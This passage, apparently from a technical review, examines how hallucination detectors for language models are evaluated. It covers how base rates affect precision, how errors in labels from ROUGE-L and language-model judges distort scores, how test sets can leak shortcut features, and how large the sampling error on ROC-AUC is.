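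Models with search tended to flag a reference after a single failed lookup, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem without a language model by searching three databases for each title. Flagging every reference whose title was missing from at least one database gave a false positive rate of 73%. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced that rate to 5%, but recall fell from 84% to 25% because many hallucinated references use the title of a real paper.

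A two-stage cascade worked much better. First, bibtex-updater checked all 1,119 references. It settled the 882 clear cases and passed the other 237 to a language model, which could make further lookups. With GPT-5.1 as the language model, the cascade had a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 3.9%, which gives a precision of 34% at a 2% base rate. With Sonnet 4.6, the precision was 35%.

These results are probably too optimistic. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so the program may detect these errors better than others. They treat the results of both bibtex-updater and the cascade as upper bounds and leave them out of their ranking. On a second set of 831 references, the cascade's false positive rate was 5.8%. At a 2% base rate, that would lower its precision to about a quarter, so most of its flags would be false alarms even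 in these favorable conditions.

### A test at a natural base rate

Kim and colleagues had to calculate precision at a low base rate because about half the examples in their benchmark are hallucinations. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured precision at a low base rate directly, on 1,161 real peer reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2024. People wrote the reviews, so the errors are reviewers' mistakes. A review counts as hallucinated if it makes a claim about the paper that the paper contradicts or doesn't support.

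Two experts checked the reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews. One was Qwen3-32B, an open model they had trained on reviews with artificially inserted errors. They used others, including Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt.

| Detector | Hallucinated reviews flagged (of 20) | Sound reviews flagged (of 1,141) | False positive rate | Precision |
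|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |

The trained detector found every known hallucination by flagging 272 reviews, nearly a quarter of the total. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That would save a person from reading the other 889 reviews, but 252 of the 272 flagged ones would be sound. Opus missed three hallucinations and wrongly flagged only three sound reviews.

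Opus's results show that high precision is possible at a base rate below 2% if the false positive rate is low enough. But the same model wrongly flagged 15% of the valid references in HALLMARK. A model's false positive rate therefore depends on the prompt and the kind of text, and a user can't assume that a low rate on one kind of text will hold on another.

Twenty cases are too few to compare the two detectors' recall. The trained detector found 20 of 20, but its true recall could be as low as about 83% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). For Opus, which found 17 of 20, the interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The three-review difference could easily be chance, but the difference in false alarms, 252 against 3 among 1,141 sound reviews, is far too large to be chance.

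The labels are another weak point. Lin and colleagues describe the two experts' work in an appendix, which doesn't report how often they agreed. If the experts overlooked a hallucination, any detector that caught it was scored as raising a false alarm. With only 20 known cases, a few oversights would noticeably change the results for recall and Opus's precision.

A separate check suggests that the trained detector's low precision is real. Lin and colleagues ran the detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, and experts who inspected 200 consecutive flags confirmed 11 (5.5%) as hallucinations. In one of them, the reviewer asked why the authors had set a threshold to 0.5, when the paper gives it as 0.2. This time the experts were looking at the flagged passages themselves, so they were less likely to overlook an error that the detector had found. Some false alarms came from reviewers who had accurately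 repeated an exaggerated claim in the paper.

### High precision from a weak detector

A high base rate has the opposite effect and can give a weak detector high precision. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of correctness in the hidden states (internal activations) of small language models as they read an answer. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers over 50 example questions to get a direction. The further an answer's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the answer is to be correct.

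To test this as a hallucination detector, they separately scored every option in 500 multiple-choice science questions, nearly all with four options. Of the 1,999 answers, 1,499 were wrong. No model had generated these wrong answers. Three quarters of the items were positives simply because a typical question has three wrong options and one right one.

The detector had a fairly weak ROC-AUC of 0.693. Armstrong and colleagues fitted normal curves to the scores and estimated that, at one threshold, the detector flagged 56.9% of the wrong answers and 29.7% of the correct ones. Its precision at that threshold was 85.2%, but flagging every answer would have given 75%, because 75% of the answers were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the high precision to this share of wrong answers.

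| Base rate | Precision if everything is flagged | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.9% |

At a base rate of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 2%. The detector's $R/F$ is only 1.9, so at any base rate a flag slightly less than doubles the odds that an answer is wrong. A reader who saw only the 85% might well prefer this detector to the one in the running example, which has an $R/F$ of 16 but a precision of 14% at a base rate of 1%.

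### When recall and false positive rate carry over

These projections all assume that a detector's recall and false positive rate will be the same in the new pool as in the test set. Apart from sampling error, this is true if only the base rate differs, but it can fail if the kinds of items also differ.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the assumption on a detector that scans stock-index prices for sudden moves and records each one as the effect of an official announcement. Official calendars show which of the recorded events were real. They ran the detector on three sets of dates with very different shares of real announcements.

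| Dates searched | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation reports) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula predicts a precision of 17.7% for the third set, close to the true value, whereas averaging the precision of the first two sets gives 95.5%. The detector's false positive rate was about 36% throughout, but this was hard to see in the first two sets because they contained so few false events.

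The result supports the carry-over assumption less than it appears to, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured in the third set, which was about 66%, compared with 90% for the central bank meetings. Carrying over the 90% would have predicted a precision of 23%, which is about a quarter too high but still much closer than 95.5%.

Hallucination detectors can wrongly flag sound text more often in use than in testing. On HalluPeer's artificial test set, about half of which is hallucinated, the trained detector had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 13%, compared with 22% on the real reviews. The difference may arise because Lin and colleagues built the artificial set from reviews that agreed with the paper's final assessment, which probably excluded many unusual reviews. If the detector had kept the same recall and false positive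 rate on the real reviews, its precision would have been about 10%, but it was 7.4%.

The change was much larger in HALLMARK when Kim and colleagues tested references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Most of the models flagged many real papers that were too recent for them to know. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false positive rate rose from 5% to 25%, and GPT-5.1's from 41% to 76%. Gemini's recall also rose, from 48% to 63%, but its precision at a 2% base rate would still fall from 16% to 5%. Opus 4.7's false positive rate stayed at about 7% in the May tests, and its precision at that base rate would be 17%. Gemini's result on older papers would greatly overstate its precision for a conference checking new submissions, which cite many recent papers.

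A projection can also be too pessimistic. Kim and colleagues tested some of the same tools on journal articles that ChatGPT had cited in short literature reviews on 42 topics. The real articles were older and easy to find in databases, and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged only 6% of them, compared with 16% of the valid references in the main test.

A detector's recall can fall when the generator improves. The ChatGPT citations came from GPT-3.5, which invented 55% of its citations, and the stronger GPT-4, which invented 18%. More of GPT-4's errors were subtle, such as the wrong authors on a real paper. Sonnet caught 94% of GPT-3.5's hallucinated citations but only 58% of GPT-4's. A better generator can therefore lower a detector's precision both by making hallucinations rarer and by making the remaining ones harder to catch.

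Recall can also differ between generators of similar size, because detectors such as semantic entropy tend to miss errors that a model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions. An error was counted as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched. The share of repeated errors ranged from 16% for one model and dataset to 77% for a different model and dataset.

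Disagreement between the answers separated the varying errors from correct answers well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the ROC-AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, around chance or worse. Part of this gap comes from having sorted the errors by agreement, but a smaller gap remained when Darshan and colleagues measured the differences between whole responses by other methods.

Suppose a detector of this kind catches 90% of varying errors and 10% of repeated ones. Its recall would be 77% on a model that repeats 16% of its errors, and 28% on a model that repeats 77% of them. If both models hallucinate 1% of the time and the detector's false positive rate is 5%, its precision would be 13% on the first model and 5% on the second.

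## How much of a score comes from the labels and the test set?

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both measure how well a detector agrees with a test set's labels, so errors in the labels distort the scores. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often label them with a program, which typically compares each answer with a short reference answer from the dataset. A detector can then score well by making the same mistakes as the program. Even with perfect labels, it can score well by picking up an accidental difference between the hallucinated and non-hallucinated items in the test set.

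### Labels based on word overlap

One common labeling program is ROUGE-L, which was developed for grading summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, calculates the share of each text those words make up, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. Answers that score below a threshold, often 0.3, count as hallucinated.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of wrong labels. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replies with a twelve-word sentence that names the author and gives the publication date, 1813. The reference answer is just "1813", so the sentence scores 0.15 and is labelled a hallucination. But "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and is labelled correct. If the reference is a single word, any answer longer than five words scores below the 0.3 threshold, even if it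 is correct.

To measure the effect on detectors, the researchers had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD). They labeled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions.

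| Source of labels | Precision against human labels | Recall against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.96 |

ROUGE-L and the judge both caught nearly all the hallucinations, but 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated were fine, as were a quarter of those the judge marked. (One passage in the paper says ROUGE has high precision, which contradicts both this table and the paper's abstract.) The researchers deliberately picked many answers on which the two disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on the full dataset.

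The next table shows how the change of labels affected ROC-AUC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and length-normalized entropy is a similar measure averaged over several samples. Eigenscore and eRank measure how spread out the model's internal activations are. The last row uses the answer's length as the score.

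| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.073 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 |

Semantic entropy ranks fifth of the six detectors with ROUGE-L labels but first with the judge's labels. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this divides the difference by the lower score. Perplexity's ROC-AUC fell by 27 points, or 31% of its original value.

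This was the worst case. For Llama, averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy and perplexity each gained about 0.01, while Eigenscore lost 0.08 and eRank lost 0.13. The two sets of labels also differed more for Mistral. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labeled 92% of Mistral's answers as hallucinated and the judge labeled 61%, compared with 76% and 57% for Llama.

None of the paper's ROC-AUC values is below 0.5, although several are barely above it. The researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round, which a user without labels couldn't do.

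PR-AUC fell further than ROC-AUC. On the same Mistral answers, semantic entropy fell from 0.956 to 0.725 and Eigenscore from 0.957 to 0.698. But random guessing would also have fallen, from 0.92 to 0.61, because the judge found fewer hallucinations, so the larger drops are not evidence that PR-AUC exposes worse detectors. Some of the PR-AUC values also can't be right. With 92% of answers labeled as hallucinations, even the worst possible ranking would score 0.78, yet the paper reports 0.664 for perplexity.

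### Answer length as a rival detector

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beats every other detector in the table, because the labels partly measure length. In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. After four repetitions, the measured ROC-AUC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length still detects wrong answers fairly well with the judge's labels, since wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.713 over the three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore. For Llama, the variation in length between samples reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Eigenscore may be mostly a measure of length, as its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

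A new detector should therefore at least beat length on the same answers. But of the three length measures tested, variation in length was the best on Llama and the worst on Mistral. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results makes length look like a stronger detector than it would be in use.

The paper's other remedy is to replace ROUGE with a language-model judge. Newer papers have begun to do this, including *CHORD* (2026), which introduces another detector and cites the same problems with word overlap.

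### What label errors cost when hallucinations are rare

A more accurate grader helps, but even a small error rate can make a test unreliable when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a grader labels the running example's 10,000 sentences and finds all 100 hallucinations, but also wrongly labels 1% of the 9,900 sound sentences as hallucinated. The test set then has 199 sentences labeled as hallucinated, and 99 of those labels are false.

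Now take a perfect detector, which scores all 100 real hallucinations above every sound sentence. The 99 mislabeled sentences are sound, so the detector scatters them among the other sound sentences, and each outscores about half of them. Its measured ROC-AUC is

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 99 \times 0.5}{199} = 0.75$$

Its PR-AUC is about 0.53, close to the 0.52 of detector A, which also ranked half of the hallucinations at the top and scattered the rest. The damage depends heavily on the base rate:

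| Base rate | True hallucinations | False labels | Perfect detector's ROC-AUC | Perfect detector's PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A grader that works well on a balanced benchmark may therefore be useless for labeling a sample of ordinary output. The base-rate problem from the previous section applies to graders as well as detectors.

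For ROC-AUC there is a general formula, which follows from a result in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019). Let $\theta$ be the share of items labeled hallucinated that really are, and $\theta'$ the share of items labeled sound that are really hallucinated. Then

$$\text{measured ROC-AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (\theta - \theta')\left(\text{true ROC-AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

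In the running example $\theta$ is 100/199 and $\theta'$ is 0, so label errors halve the difference between every detector's ROC-AUC and the chance level of 0.5. Detectors with true ROC-AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would score 0.70 and 0.65, which keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.05.

The formula assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the detector's scores, both among sound items and among hallucinated ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that the ranking of detectors then stays the same on average, unless the labels are worse than chance. ROUGE-L breaks this assumption because it tends to mislabel long answers and many detectors give long answers high scores. Such errors can raise a detector's evaluation score and change the ranking.

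Hallucinations that the grader misses lower a detector's measured scores much less than correct sentences that it wrongly marks as hallucinated. If the grader missed 20 of the 100 hallucinations and made no other mistakes, a perfect detector would have a ROC-AUC of 0.999 and a PR-AUC of about 0.81. When human time is limited, it therefore makes sense to recheck only the items that the grader marked as hallucinated. In the example, rechecking 199 sentences instead of all 10,000 would remove all 99 false hallucination labels.

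### How accurate are the judges?

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested how well automatic measures of hallucination, from word overlap to a GPT-4 judge, match human labels. Most did well on some datasets and badly on others. Q², for example, generates questions from a response and checks whether the source text gives the same answers. It had a PR-AUC of 0.82 on question answering from the HaluEval benchmark but 0.54 on HaluEval's dialogues. The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, so the choice of measure can decide which language model appears to hallucinate less. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on a text-similarity measure but raised them with the GPT-4 judge.

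One measure seemed to do fairly well on two dialogue datasets because it called every response hallucinated, and most of them were. Kulkarni and colleagues compare its PR-AUC of 0.65 with a chance level of 0.50, but the chance level rises with the share of hallucinated responses, so 0.65 could be no better than guessing.

Kulkarni and colleagues recommend a GPT-4 judge or a combination of several measures. The judge was the most consistent, with a weighted F1 (an average over both classes) of 0.66 to 0.84. The combination's PR-AUC ranged from 0.42 on one dataset to 0.96 on another, so it is hard to recommend for a new dataset.

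A judge's errors depend on how its prompt defines a hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers from three small models, checking other sources when the reference answer wasn't enough to verify a fact. They then gave the answers to several judges with different prompts. They asked in one prompt whether the reference supported the answer. In another, they told the judge to accept extra details unless they were false or contradicted the reference. The table combines the results for all three models.

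| Judge | Sound answers marked hallucinated, first prompt | Same, second prompt | Hallucinated answers missed, first prompt | Same, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

GPT-5.4 was by far the worst of the four at recognizing sound answers under the first prompt, apparently because it applied the prompt literally and rejected true details that were missing from the reference. Even a stronger judge therefore needs a clear definition. The definition also affects how detectors rank, as Kim and colleagues found with citation checkers in HALLMARK.

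Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state which definition they use, include it in the judge's prompt, and check the judge against a small set of human labels. These steps reduce labeling errors but still leave far too many when hallucinations are rare. If Opus 4.7 labeled the running example's 10,000 sentences with the error rates in the last row, it would wrongly flag about 1,070 sentences and find 86 real hallucinations. A perfect detector scored against those labels would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.54. The judges may do better on ordinary sentences than on these answers, and some of their apparent errors may be the annotator's, since a second annotator sometimes disagreed with the first.

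Other checks have been more favorable. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. That is good enough for a balanced test set, but if a judge mislabeled 3% of the sound sentences in the running example, a perfect detector would score a ROC-AUC of only 0.63.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) replaced one judge's test labels with those of a model from a different company, and each detector's ROC-AUC fell by only 0.013 to 0.024 on average. This suggests that the choice between those two judges has little effect on the scores, though both judges could make some of the same mistakes.

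Mistakes shared by the labeler and the detector are a particular problem when both are language models. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a test set in which models answer questions from long documents. The paper scores detectors against human labels and against labels from a language-model judge that was right 75% of the time.

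| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with three examples | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Prompted judge with an optimized prompt | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The first two detectors are variants of the judge that produced the labels, so they repeat many of its errors and appear excellent against those labels. When scored against human labels, all four detectors perform about equally well.

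Human labels also contain errors. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per sentence, which is expensive for long documents.

### Test sets that give the answer away

Even when the labels are correct, a test set can inflate scores if a detector can guess the labels from irrelevant features of the text. Some benchmarks, such as HaluEval, use wrong answers that a language model was asked to write. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector and got an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions. The same method got 0.66 and 0.67 on two sets of naturally occurring hallucinations, TRIVIA+ and the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so the invented answers evidently have a recognizable style.

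In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for this problem in six test sets. They ran 22 detectors on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models. In four of the test sets, the detector reads answers written in advance instead of ones the model generated freely. As a control, they built a baseline that compares only the wording of hallucinated and reference answers, without access to any model. The table compares its ROC-AUC with those of three detectors. DRIFT is their own probe, which tracks how activations change between layers, and SAPLMA is an older probe that reads a single layer.

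| Test set | Answers | Text-only baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | written in advance | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Legal questions | written in advance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | written in advance | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | written in advance | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | generated freely | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
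| RAGTruth | generated freely | not tested | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

DRIFT's ROC-AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval is lower than the text-only baseline's 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model answer the HaluEval questions freely, DRIFT's ROC-AUC fell to 0.62.

They put results above 0.85 through three checks:

1. They resampled the test set 1,000 times to get a confidence interval, whose lower end had to be above 0.80.
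2. They shuffled the labels 30 times and confirmed that the average ROC-AUC fell to about 0.5.
3. They required the detector to beat the text-only baseline by more than 0.05.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu list eight results, of which three passed, all on HaluBench. The first two checks barely separated good results from bad ones. Every result had a shuffled score of about 0.5, including those they attribute to surface text, because shuffling destroys accidental patterns as well as real ones. Only a comparison with a simple baseline can expose accidental patterns.

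The general warning is sound, but the paper's details are unreliable. The paper states that all detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table has values from 0.39 to 0.78. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The formula for the text-only baseline also gives one number per question instead of one per answer, so it isn't clear how the baseline ranked individual answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu recommend test sets with freely generated answers, but the baseline's 0.77 on HaluBench suggests that such test sets can also contain surface clues.

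### Detectors on unfamiliar data

RAGTruth has a different shortcut, the type of task. It combines three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and describing businesses from structured data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions but only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. They tested a rule that labels every business description as hallucinated and everything else as not hallucinated. Its ROC-AUC was 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal activations.

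ReDeEP's results on the separate tasks confirm the problem:

| Task | ReDeEP's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 0.58 |
| Business descriptions | 0.40 |
| All three together | 0.73 |

The combined score is higher than the score on any single task, so much of it must come from telling the tasks apart. This is easy for a detector that reads activations, since a simple probe could identify the business descriptions from them without error.

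Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. A linear probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and all five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Part of the drop could come from the labels, because people labeled RAGTruth and a language-model judge labeled the SQuAD answers. But detectors also did poorly, with ROC-AUCs from 0.45 to 0.65, when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, where the labels came from the same source. The linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, so there was little reason to expect a good score on another.

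Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing each new detector with naive rules and simple probes, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it. They also suggest building detectors for narrower problems, such as whether a model knows a particular person or place. They acknowledge that some detectors might transfer between particular pairs of datasets.

Later results on RAGTruth are more encouraging. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of a second model as it processes the text, rather than those of the model that wrote it. Its ROC-AUC is 0.894 on the combined data and 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks. Combining the tasks therefore raises its score by 3.5 points, compared with about 19 points for ReDeEP.

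## What is a gain of a few points worth?

Papers on hallucination detection commonly report a ROC-AUC one to five points higher than the previous best method, where a point is 0.01. If the labels are accurate and the test set contains no shortcuts, the value of the gain depends on how many more hallucinations the new detector catches at a threshold someone would use, and on whether the gain holds on new text.

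### From ROC-AUC to hallucinations caught

Detectors with the same ROC-AUC can have different recall at a given false positive rate, so any conversion needs an assumption about the scores. The simplest is that the scores of sound and hallucinated sentences follow two normal curves of equal width, with the hallucinated curve $d$ standard deviations higher. The difference between a random hallucinated score and a random sound one then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. ROC-AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

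$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. At a false positive rate of $F$,

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-F)\right)$$

For a ROC-AUC of 0.85, $d$ is 1.47. If only 1% of sound sentences score above the threshold, it is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and therefore 0.86 above the mean of the hallucinated sentences. About 19% of hallucinated sentences score above this threshold. The last column below is for the pool of 10,000 sentences with 100 hallucinations, where a 1% false positive rate means 99 false alarms.

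| ROC-AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 10% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 46% | 11% |
| 0.85 | 19% | 57% | 16% |
| 0.88 | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 70% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 85% | 34% |

Raising ROC-AUC from 0.85 to 0.88 catches about 25 of the 100 hallucinations instead of 19, with the same 99 false alarms. A team could instead keep catching 19 and cut the false alarms from 99 to about 58. A three-point gain is worth more near the top of the scale, where going from 0.92 to 0.95 catches about 13 more hallucinations.

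The conversion agrees fairly well with measurements from some real detectors. Obeso and colleagues' best probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.905, which converts to a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate, the same as they measured. For plain token entropy, the conversion gives 31% and they measured 30%. For semantic entropy, it also gives 31%, but they measured 39%.

### The same gain from different curves

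Much larger errors are possible when the scores of hallucinations and sound sentences have different spreads. The table below compares an old detector, which has a ROC-AUC of 0.85 and equal spreads, with two new ones that both reach 0.88. In the first new detector, the hallucinations' scores have 0.7 times the spread of the sound sentences' scores. In the second, they have 1.5 times the spread, so some hallucinations look extremely suspect and others look ordinary. The columns are false positive rates and the entries are recall, so each row gives points on a ROC curve.

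| Detector | ROC-AUC | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.85 | 19% | 43% | 57% | 73% | 83% |
| New, bunched scores | 0.88 | 10% | 38% | 59% | 80% | 90% |
| New, spread-out scores | 0.88 | 44% | 62% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the first new detector catches nine fewer hallucinations than the old one, and the second catches 25 more. The first detector's ROC curve crosses the old one's at a false positive rate of about 9%, and its whole three-point gain in ROC-AUC comes from rates above that. A reader who knows only that ROC-AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.88 can't tell which of the two detectors a paper has produced.

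A gain in PR-AUC is even harder to interpret, because its size changes with the base rate. The next table shows the PR-AUC in large pools for the equal-width detectors with ROC-AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88.

| Base rate | PR-AUC of the 0.85 detector | PR-AUC of the 0.88 detector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The detector improves by the same amount in all three rows. At a 1% false positive rate, the improved detector catches six more of every 100 hallucinations, yet a paper could report the gain as three, eight or five points of PR-AUC. The PR-AUC gain doesn't consistently rise or fall as hallucinations become rarer, so there is no simple correction for it.

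### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind of text would give a different score. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, provided a quick way to estimate the size of this variation. With $A$ for ROC-AUC, $n_H$ hallucinated items and $n_S$ sound ones, the variance of the measured score is

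$$\text{Var}(A) = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_H-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_S-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_H\,n_S}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random hallucinated items both score higher than the same random sound item, and $Q_2$ estimates the chance that one random hallucinated item scores higher than two random sound items. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated AUC.

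If a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.85 on the pool of 10,000 sentences, then $Q_1$ is 0.739, $Q_2$ is 0.781 and $A^2$ is 0.7225. The three terms of the numerator are 0.13, 1.65 and 579.9. Dividing their sum by 990,000 gives a variance of 0.00059 and a standard error of 0.024, so the interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.90. A three-point gain is smaller than the margin of about five points on either side of the estimate.

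Almost all of the variance comes from the third term. Dividing that term by $n_H n_S$ gives roughly $(Q_2-A^2)/n_H$, because the number of sound sentences cancels. The precision of the estimate therefore depends mainly on how many hallucinations the test set contains.

| Hallucinated | Sound | 95% interval around 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±0.054 |
| 100 | 9,900 | ±0.048 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.017 |
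| 1,000 | 99,000 | ±0.015 |

Adding 9,800 sound sentences to a balanced set of 200 hardly narrows the interval. Narrowing it to ±0.01 at a base rate of 1% would take about 2,260 hallucinations, which means labeling about 226,000 sentences.

Medical researchers use the formula before a study to check whether they have enough patients. For example, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* examines a blood test for distinguishing two courses of acute lung failure. With 41 patients expected in one group, 152 in the other and a ROC-AUC of 0.75, the interval was 0.66 to 0.84. Few papers on hallucination detectors include this calculation.

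The formula uses only the score and the two counts, so it assumes a shape for the curve, but this seems to cause little error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method (described below), which uses the full curve, on 40 sets of results from drug-discovery software. The methods agreed very closely, and the two sets on which they disagreed most had only eight and sixteen positives.

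A more serious problem is that the formula treats items as independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* (2026) warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. Sentences from one response, or tokens from one sentence, pose the same problem. A detector may get dozens of tokens in one response wrong together, so 5,000 hallucinated tokens from 50 responses provide much less information than 5,000 independent ones would. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole responses instead of tokens.

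The intervals that Li and colleagues report for OpenHalDet, their benchmark of 16 detectors, show how much the size of a test set matters. They computed these intervals with the bootstrap. They drew hallucinated and correct answers at random, with replacement, until they had a new test set of the original size, and then recomputed the score. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

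| Test set | Answers | Best of ten detectors | ROC-AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 1,964 | MIND | 0.860 | 0.846 to 0.876 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 154 | MIND | 0.753 | 0.675 to 0.823 |
| HumanEval (programming tasks) | 33 | Self-evaluation | 0.867 | 0.726 to 0.970 |

MIND is a classifier that uses the model's internal activations, while in self-evaluation the model judges whether its own answer is true. On HumanEval, nine of the ten reported scores are multiples of 1/230, and the tenth is halfway between two multiples, as a tie would produce. This is consistent with ten answers of one kind and 23 of the other. With that split, one answer from the smaller group could move the score by up to ten points. These intervals also leave out variation from retraining the detectors or generating new answers.

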